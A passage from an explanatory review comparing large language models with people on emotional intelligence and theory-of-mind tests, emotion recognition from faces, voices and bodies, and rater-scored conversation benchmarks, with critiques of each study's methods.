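Even that comparison is unfair to people on the last two tests in the table. These tests ask people what they would think or do, whereas Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task as choosing the correct option. Someone who admits they would blame themselves loses marks even if they know self-blame does no good. On the regulation test, picking two of the four reactions at random would earn 50% on average, so the human score of 56% probably reflects people's habits more than their knowledge. On the other three tests, the models still scored much higher, averaging 80% compared with 60% for people.

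Schlegel and colleagues argue that, if anything, the tests overstate how well people handle emotions in daily life. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, their summary of the research, points out that people often do worse than they could because they are tired, stressed or would rather not know what someone feels. Models don't get tired, so this is a good argument for comparing them with people as they usually behave, but it doesn't show how they compare with experts.

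### Tests written by ChatGPT

Writing a good test question is harder than choosing an answer from a list, so Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. They first told it the correct answers to any questions it had missed, then asked for new scenarios, response options and answers. To check whether it had just reworded the originals, they had 434 people rate how similar the old and new scenarios were. For 88% of the 105 new scenarios, the average similarity rating was below 5 out of 7 against every original.

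Another 467 people then each took one original test and ChatGPT's version of it. Average difficulty was statistically equivalent, with people getting 62% right on the originals and 63% on the new versions. But large differences between individual tests cancelled out. People scored 69% on a short form of the original emotion management test and 93% on ChatGPT's version, which was too easy to be much use. They scored 68% on the original test of naming pairs of emotions and 47% on the new version, where few people chose the answer marked correct on some questions. Those questions may be hard, or ChatGPT-4 may have marked the wrong answers as correct.

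People's scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46, which is less weak than it sounds because the tests are unreliable, and that limits how strongly they can correlate. For managing other people's emotions, the original had a reliability of 0.49 and the new version 0.43, so the highest correlation one could expect was √(0.49 × 0.43), or 0.46. The observed correlation was 0.42, so the new version seems to measure nearly the same thing as the old one. For pairs of emotions, the limit was 0.50 and the observed correlation only 0.27, so ChatGPT-4 was less successful there.

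Schlegel and colleagues could establish that the new and original tests were equivalent only in difficulty. They couldn't establish equivalence for clarity, realism, variety of content, internal consistency (how well a test's questions agree with one another), or correlations with a vocabulary test and with another test of emotional intelligence. This doesn't show that the tests differ on those properties, and all the estimated differences were small. The new tests did slightly better on realism and slightly worse on variety. Their average correlation with other emotional intelligence tests was 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the originals. In the press release, Schlegel calls the new tests "as reliable, clear and realistic as the original tests". That is roughly right for clarity and realism but overstates their reliability, which varied a lot from test to test.

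### EmoBench

A model can answer many questions about emotion by knowing which feelings usually go with which events, such as sadness with loss. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to write questions for *EmoBench* that could not be answered this way. In one, a teacher gives F as the highest mark because he thinks it stands for "full", and a student has just received an F. The right answer is pride, but models tended to choose disappointment.

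EmoBench has 400 questions, in English and Chinese. Half test understanding, and a model scores only if it identifies both the emotion and its cause. The other half test application, which means choosing the most effective thing to do or say in a dilemma. For these, four annotators each split one point among the options in steps of 0.25, and the option with the highest average counted as correct. They agreed closely, at 0.85 where 1 is perfect. The models answered every question with the options in four different orders, so favouring the first option couldn't raise their scores.

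GPT-4 was the best model on EmoBench, scoring 60% on understanding and 76% on application in English. The 48 people who answered samples of 30 questions did better than GPT-4 on average on both halves, though only slightly on application. In Schlegel and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-4 beat people comfortably, so whether this generation of models was above or below the human average depended on the test. However, only 12 people took each half in each language, so EmoBench's human average is rough. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and its score will be useful for less time than EmoBench's method of writing questions that can't be answered from familiar patterns.

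### Tests of theory of mind

In the false-belief task, the classic test of theory of mind, someone puts an object away and leaves, and someone else moves it. The test-taker has to say where the first person will look for it. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave models this task and four others, and gave each task to about 50 people for comparison. Both GPT-4 and people were near perfect on the false-belief task. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining stories about complicated motives, but worse at recognising a faux pas.

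GPT-4 failed because it was too cautious to commit to an answer. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 correctly identified such remarks as hurtful, but when asked whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, it usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every question right. LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original version, but further tests suggested that it simply tended to answer that characters didn't know things.

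Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. "I think that you believe that she knows" is third-order because it involves three mental states. Their true-or-false questions went up to the sixth order. They collected 29,259 answers from British adults and used the majority answer to each question as the human answer. This is a higher standard than the average person, because individual mistakes largely cancel out, and GPT-4 matched it overall. They also report that GPT-4 exceeded adults at the sixth order (93% against 82%), but by their own statistical test this difference could be chance. At the fifth order, people were reliably better (98% against 82%).

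A later experiment is a clearer case of a model beating adults. People who know where an object really is tend to overestimate how likely an uninformed person is to look there, a bias known as the curse of knowledge. In results in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was nearly perfect on a task that tests for this bias and showed none of the bias that adults had shown in 2007. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse. The task is narrow, but the facts of the story determine the right answer, so GPT-5's advantage doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about emotions.

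Models do less well when they have to do more than answer a question about one moment. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether they could plan and act to bring about particular beliefs in others. GPT-5 did better than people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and two smaller Claude models did worse. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that models on average fell 44.7% short of people on DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change over a series of scenes. But *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a system that keeps an explicit record of each character's changing mental state scored 96% on 1,420 DynToM questions. Models may therefore have more trouble keeping track of what has happened than understanding people.

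### Using what one knows about other people

Knowing what someone believes is of little use to a model that then ignores it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested the two things separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

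- Mental state: is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Judgment: if she pays, is that reasonable? (Yes.)

Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers later added newer models, including GPT-5.

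| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

All five models almost always answer correctly that Mary is unaware of the mould, but several then predict or judge her behaviour as if she knew about it. In another story, a venomous snake is hidden in a toolbox, and GPT-4o predicted that a neighbour who saw only the toolbox would call animal control. Prompting it to think step by step didn't help, because its reasoning started from the danger of the snake and left out what the neighbour could see. Some of the very low judgment scores may come from the word "reasonable", which could be read to mean that buying mouldy chips is a good idea. But Gu and colleagues report that people answer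 the three questions more consistently than models do.

Reminding models of their own answer to the first question often helps a lot. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgment, though GPT-4o still reached only 42% on judgment. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found similar effects in three small models. A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on behaviour from 29% to 63%. Showing it an answered example had about the same effect on behaviour but lowered its score on judgment from 26% to 14%. So at least part of the problem is that models don't use what they know unless prompted. However, the reminder also makes the question easier by indicating which fact matters.

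It isn't clear how far the newest models have closed the gap. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested two 2026 models on 891 SimpleToM questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 67% right and GPT-5.6-Luna 50%, compared with GPT-5's average of 68% on the full set. The paper doesn't report separate scores for the three types of question. The models had to reply with only an option's label, which may have prevented useful reasoning. Across the paper's nine benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Luna scored slightly lower than a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which makes the scores doubtful as a measure of how well the two models understand people.

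### Have the models seen the answers?

Models train on much of the public internet, where the full questions for three of Schlegel and colleagues' five tests are available. A model might have memorised the answers or trained on discussions of them. But the models scored highest on the Geneva regulation test, whose questions are copyrighted and so should be harder to find online.

Newly written questions are stronger evidence than published ones. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of the published questions, with the same logic but different stories, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the originals. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas stories, but it had done so badly on the old ones that memorisation is unlikely to explain the drop. Street and colleagues wrote all their stories from scratch and left them out of their paper so that future models wouldn't learn them.

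Memorised answers therefore can't explain most of the models' success. A model could still have learned the general pattern of a test, since there are many stories in which someone leaves the room and an object is moved. New questions with the same logic don't rule this out. EmoBench and SimpleToM are more informative because their questions break familiar patterns or require a further step, and models did worse on both.

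### Do the keys reward textbook advice?

Workplace guides often recommend talking to one's manager, so a model trained on them could choose that answer without understanding Michael. If the answer keys always favoured this sort of response, high scores would show little more than knowledge of conventional advice.

A model can't score well on the Geneva management test by always choosing the same way of handling conflict, because each of the five ways is correct in exactly four of the 20 questions. Always choosing compromise, for example, would score 20%. The models averaged 75%, so they must have been adjusting their answers to the situation.

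Models can lose marks by giving textbook advice. In one EmoBench question, Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Models tended to have Peter apologise and promise to improve, which would have suited a complaint from a boss. The annotators preferred a joke in return, because the friend was only teasing. Sabour and colleagues found that models often overlooked the relationship between the people involved.

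A harder problem is that two of the tests take their correct answers from psychologists' theories of emotion, which were presumably in the models' training data. Applying those theories correctly is a real part of emotional intelligence if the theories are right. But if they are wrong, or true only in some cultures, a model that has learned them will be marked correct for repeating the answer key's mistakes. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests come from Australia and Switzerland, and that the best response to an emotion may be different elsewhere.

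### How high can the scores go?

When experts write a test's answer key, as they did for the Situational Test of Emotion Management, people and models can at best agree with them. The false-belief task can't show whether people or models are better, because both get nearly everything right.

Tests can avoid both limits if the questions are hard and the facts of the story determine the answers, as with questions about sixth-order beliefs and the curse of knowledge. This works much better for beliefs than for emotions, because a story can establish what Lisa knew about the curtains, but whether Jill would prefer an apology or a change of subject is partly a matter of opinion.

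### Small changes of wording

In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that models failed false-belief tasks after trivial changes, such as making the container transparent so the character could see inside. He took this as evidence that the models were following a familiar script. Strachan and colleagues confirmed that GPT models did poorly on such variants, but also gave the variants to 757 people, who failed half of them. Failing an altered task therefore doesn't prove that someone lacks a theory of mind.

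The format of a question can affect a model's score as much as its content does. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 did much better on questions about nested beliefs when it had to answer without a list of options, so the usual multiple-choice format had understated its ability.

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions. Llama-3.1-8B got 55% of SimpleToM's judgment questions right in Gu and colleagues' study, but 26% in Saxena and colleagues'. Gu's team had the model write out an answer, while Saxena's team compared the probabilities it gave to the two options, which may explain the difference. That gap is larger than the 25 points separating models from people in Schlegel and colleagues' study. Larger models' scores may vary less, but researchers can only find out by asking the same questions in several ways.

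## Recognising emotion from faces, voices and bodies

A written test describes what has happened and often what was said. In ordinary life, people have to pick up much of this from a face, a tone of voice or a slumped posture. In studies of people, this skill looks the most separate from general intelligence. Engineers call the attempt to give it to machines "affective computing". Rosalind Picard of MIT introduced the term in a 1995 paper, and in her 1997 book *Affective Computing* she proposed computers that recognise, respond to and even simulate emotions. She later co-founded Affectiva, one of several companies that have sold software for reading emotions from faces.

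### From a recording to a prediction

*What You Feel Is Not What They See*, by El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), shows how engineers typically build a system that recognises emotion from speech. They start with recordings, in this case 237 hours of podcast conversation cut into about 152,000 short segments. Listeners then label each segment with the emotion they hear. El-Tawil and colleagues took a neural network that had already learned general features of speech from unlabelled audio, and adjusted its last few layers until its outputs came close to the listeners' labels. The trained network can then predict how listeners would label a new segment.

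Multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images, audio or video, don't need this special training. A researcher can show one a clip and ask what the person feels, but still needs labels to check the answer.

Emotion labels are either categories, such as "angry" or "sad", or ratings on scales, usually one for pleasantness (valence) and one for how calm or excited someone is (arousal). Ratings can capture mild and mixed feelings that fit no single word, but they lose some distinctions. For example, fear and anger can get similar ratings because both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

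Accuracy, the percentage of clips a system labels correctly, is a misleading measure when one emotion category dominates. Suppose that 80 of 100 clips are neutral, 10 are happy and 10 are angry. A program that always answers "neutral" is 80% accurate, although it can't recognise any emotion. Researchers can instead calculate the accuracy for each category and average the results, which gives this program (100 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, or 33%. A more useful program might get 60 of the neutral clips right, 7 of the happy ones and 6 of the angry ones. Its plain accuracy is lower, at 73%, but its category average is higher, at (75 + 70 + 60) ÷ 3, or 68%.

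For ratings, El-Tawil and colleagues use the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it is lower when ratings are consistently too high or too low. If a speaker rates the pleasantness of three moments at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a system rates them at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the concordance is 0.25.

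### Which emotion counts as the true one?

All these measures compare a system's answer with a label, so their meaning depends on where the label came from. In acted recordings, the label is usually the emotion the actor was trying to show, whether or not the actor felt it. In most recordings of natural behaviour, it is what observers thought the person felt. Occasionally it is what the person reported feeling.

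Suppose ten people watch a video of the colleague who was passed over for promotion saying that she is fine. Seven think she is calm and three think she is hurt. That evening she tells a friend she was hurt. A system that answers "hurt" agrees with her but is marked wrong if the majority vote is used as the correct answer. As with consensus scoring, a system judged by votes can outscore most individual observers but can at best match the crowd. Only her own report or a later action, such as resigning, could show that the system read her better than people did.

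A model that matches most people's judgements can also copy their prejudices. People readily judge strangers' characters from their faces, with little justification. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o's choice of face matched human prejudice 81% of the time for favourable traits and 72% for unfavourable ones.

Self-reports have problems too, since people forget, conceal things and lack words for what they feel. Physical measurements can't replace them. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that bodily changes, such as those in heart rate, don't reliably distinguish one emotion from another, so scientists always rely on somebody's judgement. The paper objects to calling agreement between such judgements "accuracy".

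El-Tawil and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on whose ratings they used as labels. They tested their systems on 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. The speech network's arousal ratings agreed with observers' ratings at 0.48, but with the speakers' own at only 0.03. The observers couldn't tell how worked up the speakers felt either, as their average ratings agreed with the speakers' at −0.18.

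A general-purpose language model that read transcripts of the monologues judged pleasantness about as well as a group of people did, though neither did very well. The model agreed with the speakers at 0.34, and the observers' average agreed with them at 0.35.

People did much better than the best system on a second dataset, of acted conversations. Observers agreed with the actors' own ratings of pleasantness at 0.78, compared with 0.42 for the best system. However, the actors rated themselves after watching their recordings, so they were partly observers of their own behaviour. This probably made it easier for other observers to agree with them.

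The language model did much better when speakers talked about things that mattered to them personally. Its agreement with the speakers on pleasantness was 0.8 for the most significant monologues and near zero for the least significant. People may show their feelings more openly when the subject matters to them, or they may have more extreme feelings, which are easier to tell apart. El-Tawil and colleagues found that significance was almost unrelated to pleasantness, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because very happy and very sad monologues would cancel out. The same language model also decided which monologues were significant, and people only spot-checked its decisions.

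### What a face gives away

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the common assumption that each emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a pout for sadness. For anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, they examined whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel the emotion, and whether they make it only then.

People usually don't make the expected face when they feel an emotion. One analysis in the review pooled 47 studies of 3,599 people and found that the expected face appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average. The intensity of the expression correlated with measures of the emotion at 0.32. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but a system that looked only for scowls would miss most cases of anger.

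Few studies report how often people make a facial expression without feeling the matching emotion, which is just as important. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people in a meeting are angry and 2 of those 10 scowl, while 5 of the other 90 scowl because they are concentrating. Software that detected scowls perfectly and labelled them as anger would be wrong about 5 of the 7 people it flagged.

Smiles are also an unreliable sign of emotion. Psychologists have long treated a smile that crinkles the eyes as a sign of real happiness. But in two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in the first and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone when they smiled, which suggests that the smile was at least partly a message to other people.

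Expressions that people pose on request fit emotional stereotypes much better than spontaneous ones do. This is a problem for AI because posed faces are easy to collect and label, but a system that does well on them may do badly on faces in a real meeting. Professional actors responding to detailed scenarios produce less stereotyped expressions than people posing on request. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent expressions.

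Culture also affects how people interpret faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret a wide-eyed gasp as a threat, whereas Westerners interpret it as fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured the spontaneous expressions of people in small, remote societies during emotional events, so nobody knows whether those expressions differ too.

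Psychologists who see expressions as evolved signals dispute this picture. Dacher Keltner and a co-author had already accused Barrett, over an earlier newspaper article, of trying to undermine the science showing that people everywhere interpret expressions in similar ways. One of Keltner's own studies supports his side. Students from China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States posed 22 emotions, and the researchers found moderate to strong evidence of a common pose for anger, fear and surprise. Barrett and colleagues respond that poses show what people believe about expressions, which may differ from what their faces do.

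Another objection is that six stereotyped faces are too narrow a test. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* mentions smiles of embarrassment and sympathetic vocalizations, which a count of scowls and pouts would miss. A system that learned from many subtle cues could do better than we would expect from the 19% figure.

Barrett and colleagues claim only that the meaning of faces depends on context, not that faces are uninformative. Barrett's later article *Context Reconsidered* uses a photograph of Serena Williams's face, which viewers see differently once they learn that she had just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. The review is therefore a strong argument against software meant to read emotions from faces alone, which EU law now bans from most uses in workplaces and schools, but a weaker one against systems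 that also process what people say and have information about what has happened to them.

### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

In the best-known human test of this kind, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people look at 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around the eyes and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. Young (2025), in *The ‘Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test’ may be less robust*, reports that the test has featured in more than 1,500 studies.

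GPT-4o does much better than the average person on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, ran the model 100 times and compared its scores with those of 17,680 people. GPT-4o averaged 90% and the people 71%. On a newer multiracial version with 37 colour photographs, it averaged 83% and 9,295 people averaged 62%.

Akben and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that GPT-4o outperforms people at every level of ability. They compared the best people with the model's best runs and the worst people with its worst runs. Since every run used the same model, the differences between runs are mostly luck, and the model's average is the fairer figure to compare people with. About 500 of the 17,680 volunteers scored 91% or more, and some got every question right, which GPT-4o never did. The volunteers may also have been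 a slightly weak comparison group, because their average falls just below the normal range of 26 to 30 correct answers (72% to 83%) reported in *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*.

Akben and colleagues also had groups of 5 to 90 people vote on each answer. They estimate that the groups would get 99.8% of the original test right, compared with 95.9% for groups of GPT-4o runs. However, a large enough group of people is bound to do well on this test. The photographs came from magazines, so nobody knows what the people in them felt, and the test's creators kept only those for which most people chose the intended word.

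The multiracial version allows a better comparison because its correct answers are the mental states that the people in the photographs were posing. Groups of people still scored higher than GPT-4o, 96.0% to 92.4%. Voting helps people because their different mistakes tend to cancel out, but it does little for GPT-4o because the model keeps making the same ones.

*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2024) also found that the model beat people on both versions of the test. Memorised answers can't explain its success, because the multiracial version first appeared online months after the model's training data ended. But the advantage vanished when the photographs were turned upside down. On the original test, people's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points and GPT-4o's by more than 50. On the multiracial version, the model did worse than random guessing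 and often mistook threatening eyes for scared ones, which people rarely did. The result suggests that GPT-4o doesn't process faces the way people do, so a high score on standard photographs may not carry over to unusual angles or poor lighting. However, few people need to read upside-down faces, and GPT models have trouble with rotated images in general.

The model was also more accurate on White faces than on non-White ones, while the people in the study showed no significant difference in accuracy. However, OwnYourAI's *Evaluation of cross-ethnic emotion recognition capabilities in multimodal large language models*, a company's summary of another study, reports that GPT-4o did equally well on White, Black and Korean faces. There is even less evidence on whether models recognise emotion equally well in old and young faces.

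The test may favour language models. *A multi-site psychometric evaluation* (2026) found that people's scores depended on how familiar they were with the words, and that in a quarter of trials a wrong answer described the photograph about as well as the right one. A model with a very large vocabulary therefore has an advantage that doesn't come from reading the eyes. McLean Hospital's *Study Finds Deep Biases in Standard Measures of Social Cognition* (2019) describes research that concluded the test may also mismeasure people who are non-White or less educated.

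### Bodies, voices and whole faces

Still photographs leave out movement and sound. Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, tested how well three of Google's Gemini models recognise emotion from each. The models watched 36 clips of actors filmed from the neck down and listened to 42 recordings of actors speaking nonsense sentences, so they could not rely on faces or words. The human scores for comparison came from earlier studies in which 1,231 people judged the bodies and 427 judged the voices.

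The best model, an experimental version of Gemini Pro 2, scored 71% at recognising emotion from bodies, compared with 77% for people. On voices, it scored 47% and people scored 45%, a difference too small to tell which did better. Results also differed between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, which these averages don't show.

| | People | Gemini Pro 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies, pleasant emotions | 76% | 85% |
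| Bodies, unpleasant emotions | 77% | 59% |
| Voices, pleasant emotions | 45% | 53% |
| Voices, unpleasant emotions | 46% | 44% |

None of the three models ever recognised "hurt" from an actor's body. An assistant with this weakness would be least reliable when its user was in distress. Piterman and colleagues suspect that developers cause the problem by rewarding models for agreeable answers, but didn't test this.

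The exact percentages deserve some caution. The test used only two clips for each emotion, and playing each clip to a model 20 times doesn't broaden the selection. It also included only clips that between 40% and 95% of people had recognised. This removed the clips that people find hardest but not the ones that models find hardest, which probably helped people. The tests took place in early 2025, and developers have since replaced all three models.

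Models seem to have more trouble with spontaneous behaviour than with acting. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), they judged arousal well in laboratory recordings of actors but poorly in recordings of parliamentary debates. On *EmotionHallucer* (2025), a benchmark that checks whether models make false claims about emotions, models did best on written questions, worse on images, and worst on audio and video.

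Almost no studies fairly compare people with the newest models at reading emotion from whole faces. According to eMHIC's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, GPT-4o correctly labelled 86% of a standard set of posed faces, though the models in that study often mistook fear for surprise. The technology research firm AIMultiple got much worse results in 2026 when it tested 12 models on 70 images. They recognised happiness 89% of the time, but fear only 38% and anger 22%, compared with 14% for guessing. The test had ten images per emotion and no human scores on the same images, so it is impossible to say how much of the error was due to the models, as people might have misread some of the faces too.

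### Can a model tell what a storyteller felt?

Studies of "empathic accuracy" come closest to showing whether a machine can read people better than people do, because they use the person's own report as the standard. Someone tells a true, emotional story on video and then rates their own feelings, and other people try to guess the ratings. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* describes two ways of scoring the guesses. The first correlates the viewer's second-by-second ratings of how positive the storyteller felt with the storyteller's own. In the second, the viewer guesses the storyteller's ratings of 12 emotions and can earn up to 8 points for each. If the storyteller rates her sadness at 7 and the viewer guesses 5, the viewer loses 2 points.

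*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with 127 students at recognising the emotions of people telling stories on video. The models read transcripts, while some students read the same transcripts and others watched the videos. The models did as well as the students or better, on both positive and negative emotions, even though some students could see the storytellers' faces and hear their voices.

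This is better evidence than the Eyes test that models can match or beat ordinary people at reading feelings, because the correct answer doesn't depend on how many people choose it. It doesn't show that models beat therapists, or friends who know the storyteller well. A model might also succeed by knowing how people usually feel in a given situation. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) points to this possibility. Models estimated what viewers had felt while watching videos, and did well for broad types of video but less well for individual ones.

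The storytellers were also trying to make themselves understood, so a transcript contained much of what they felt. The colleague who says she is fine is trying to hide her feelings, and a model that read only her words would miss the flat voice that reveals them.

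## Conversations scored by raters

A model that infers that the colleague is hurt still has to work out what to say to her. A multiple-choice test supplies the possible replies and ends before she can respond. Researchers have therefore started asking models to write their own side of a conversation, which people or other AI models then judge.

Xuhui Zhou, Hao Zhu and colleagues released an early example, SOTOPIA, in October 2023. Two AI models play characters who each have a private goal, and they talk for several turns. A judge then scores each character on seven measures, including whether it reached its goal and whether the relationship suffered, because a character can do the first at the expense of the second. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 reached its goals less often than people did. In *SI-Bench*, Huang, Zhao and Gao (2025) say this kind of test adds the back-and-forth that multiple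 choice lacks, but they object that scripted settings and simulated characters leave out the shifting tactics of real conversations.

Many later benchmarks have less back-and-forth, partly because long conversations are expensive to judge. EQ-Bench 3 has 45 role-plays about topics such as relationship conflicts and disputes at work. According to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* page, most of them use pre-written prompts over three turns. In those, the user's second message is the same whatever the model's first reply.

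### How the ratings work

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on FACET, a benchmark of 480 items in both English and Chinese. Of these items, 300 have a set answer. The others present a message from someone who is upset, and each model writes a single reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the replies in pairs and chose the better one in each pair.

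Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, turn results like these into one number per contestant. The difference between two ratings gives the share of contests that the lower-rated contestant should win:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(difference ÷ 400))

Contestants with equal ratings should each win half the time, and someone rated 400 points lower should win one contest in eleven. After each contest, both ratings move in proportion to how surprising the result was. If a rating can move by at most 32 points, a contestant with a 10% chance of winning gains about 29 points for a win and loses about 3 for a loss.

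In FACET's Chinese conversations, Kimi-K2 had a rating of 1213.8 and GPT-5 had 824.9. With that gap of 388.9, GPT-5 should win 9.6% of its comparisons against Kimi-K2, excluding draws. It won 11.5%, which is close. Lv and colleagues also report GPT-5's results against two other models, but the formula is less accurate for most of those results.

| GPT-5's opponent | Language | Wins the ratings imply | Actual wins |
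|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | Chinese | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chinese | 21% | 34% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | Chinese | 8% | 35% |
| Kimi-K2 | English | 14% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | English | 22% | 25% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | English | 32% | 9% |

One reason is that FACET's ratings aren't pure Elo ratings. Lv and colleagues used TrueSkill, a related system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and they made decisive wins change a rating more than narrow ones. Each model's overall rating is also an average of its ratings on five skills.

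Another possible reason is that the quality of a reply doesn't fit on a single scale. In Chinese, GPT-5 won three times as often against Doubao, the top-rated model, as against Kimi-K2, which came second. Elo ratings can't represent that, because under Elo every model should win less often against a higher-rated opponent. FACET's ratings therefore show roughly which models the judge preferred, but they poorly predict how often one model would beat another.

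### Right answers and poor replies

GPT-5 ranked second of the nine models on FACET's items with set answers, scoring 63% in Chinese and 54% in English, but its replies ranked last in Chinese and second to last in English. Kimi-K2 scored only 52% and 47% on the items with set answers, but its replies ranked second in Chinese and first in English.

One item shows what GPT-5 did wrong. A woman has cooked a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift. The week before, he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao's reply pointed out the painful contrast between the birthday he remembered and the anniversary he forgot. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of solutions.

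Lv and colleagues conclude that a language model's skill at understanding emotions can differ from its skill at responding to them. That may be true, but GPT-5's replies could also reflect a habit. Wild and colleagues distinguish people's usual performance from their best, and the distinction applies here because FACET measured how models reply by default. Telling GPT-5 to drop the lists and write like a friend might have raised its rating a great deal without making it any better at understanding people.

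All nine models had difficulty identifying hidden emotions. In one item, Mary has caught her husband deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. He denies it, and she remarks that he and the ex are chatting so happily that perhaps she should leave them to it. The correct label for Mary's emotion is anger or dissatisfaction. The best score on such items was 58% in Chinese and 38% in English, compared with 67% and 60% for emotions that people stated openly. Models tended to mistake resistance for hurt, as when a junior employee answered vague criticism by asking whether his critic had any specific suggestions.

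The models may have read Mary correctly despite their low scores. They had to choose from 62 emotions, including anger, annoyance, irritability, resentment, aversion and dissatisfaction, and got no credit for a close answer. Lv and colleagues didn't give the items to ordinary people, who might also have struggled to pick the expected word.

Some of the test's set answers are debatable too. In one item, a bride asks the best man whether he has noticed anything unusual about the groom, who behaved promiscuously at his bachelor party. The answer scored as correct is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Plenty of sensible people would instead choose the option of suggesting that she talk to the groom.

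### Replies to real messages

Huang and colleagues, who work for the Chinese social-networking company Hello Group, collected 2,221 real conversations from a social app. Each ends with a message that is awkward to answer, such as a sarcastic remark, a rejection or a question meant to test how serious the other person is. Eight models analysed the last message and wrote a reply. Three graduate students in psychology and linguistics scored the results for 312 of the conversations, giving 0, 5 or 10 points for each quality.

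The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was much better than the human expert at analysing the messages. It scored 8.0 to the expert's 5.7 for identifying the other person's motivation, and 9.1 to 7.0 for identifying their emotional attitude. But the expert wrote better replies, scoring 6.4 to Gemini's 5.9. The other seven models' replies scored between 4.5 and 5.5.

This is weak evidence about people in general, because the "expert" was one graduate student with a background in psychology. Another student, more or less charming, might have beaten Gemini easily or lost to it. The models' advantage in analysis is also hard to interpret, because they wrote longer and more detailed analyses than the student, and the scoring gave full marks only for deep insight. A person may recognize sarcasm immediately but see no reason to write a paragraph about it.

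Models did best on direct challenges, such as a demand that someone prove their worth, and worst on euphemism, ambiguity, sarcasm and vagueness. This agrees with FACET's result on hidden emotions, and here the messages came from real people.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether models reply better if they analyse the message first. In direct comparisons, the annotators preferred the reply written without analysis for every model and for the student. In one case, a model that analysed the message decided to change the subject and did so abruptly. Without the analysis, it turned an awkward negotiation about a phone call into light companionship. But Huang and colleagues overstate the result when they say that analysis consistently makes replies worse. With analysis, GPT-4o's average score rose from 4.5 to 5.1, Qwen 2.5 Max's also rose, and Claude 4 Opus's rose slightly.

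### Asking the person in the conversation

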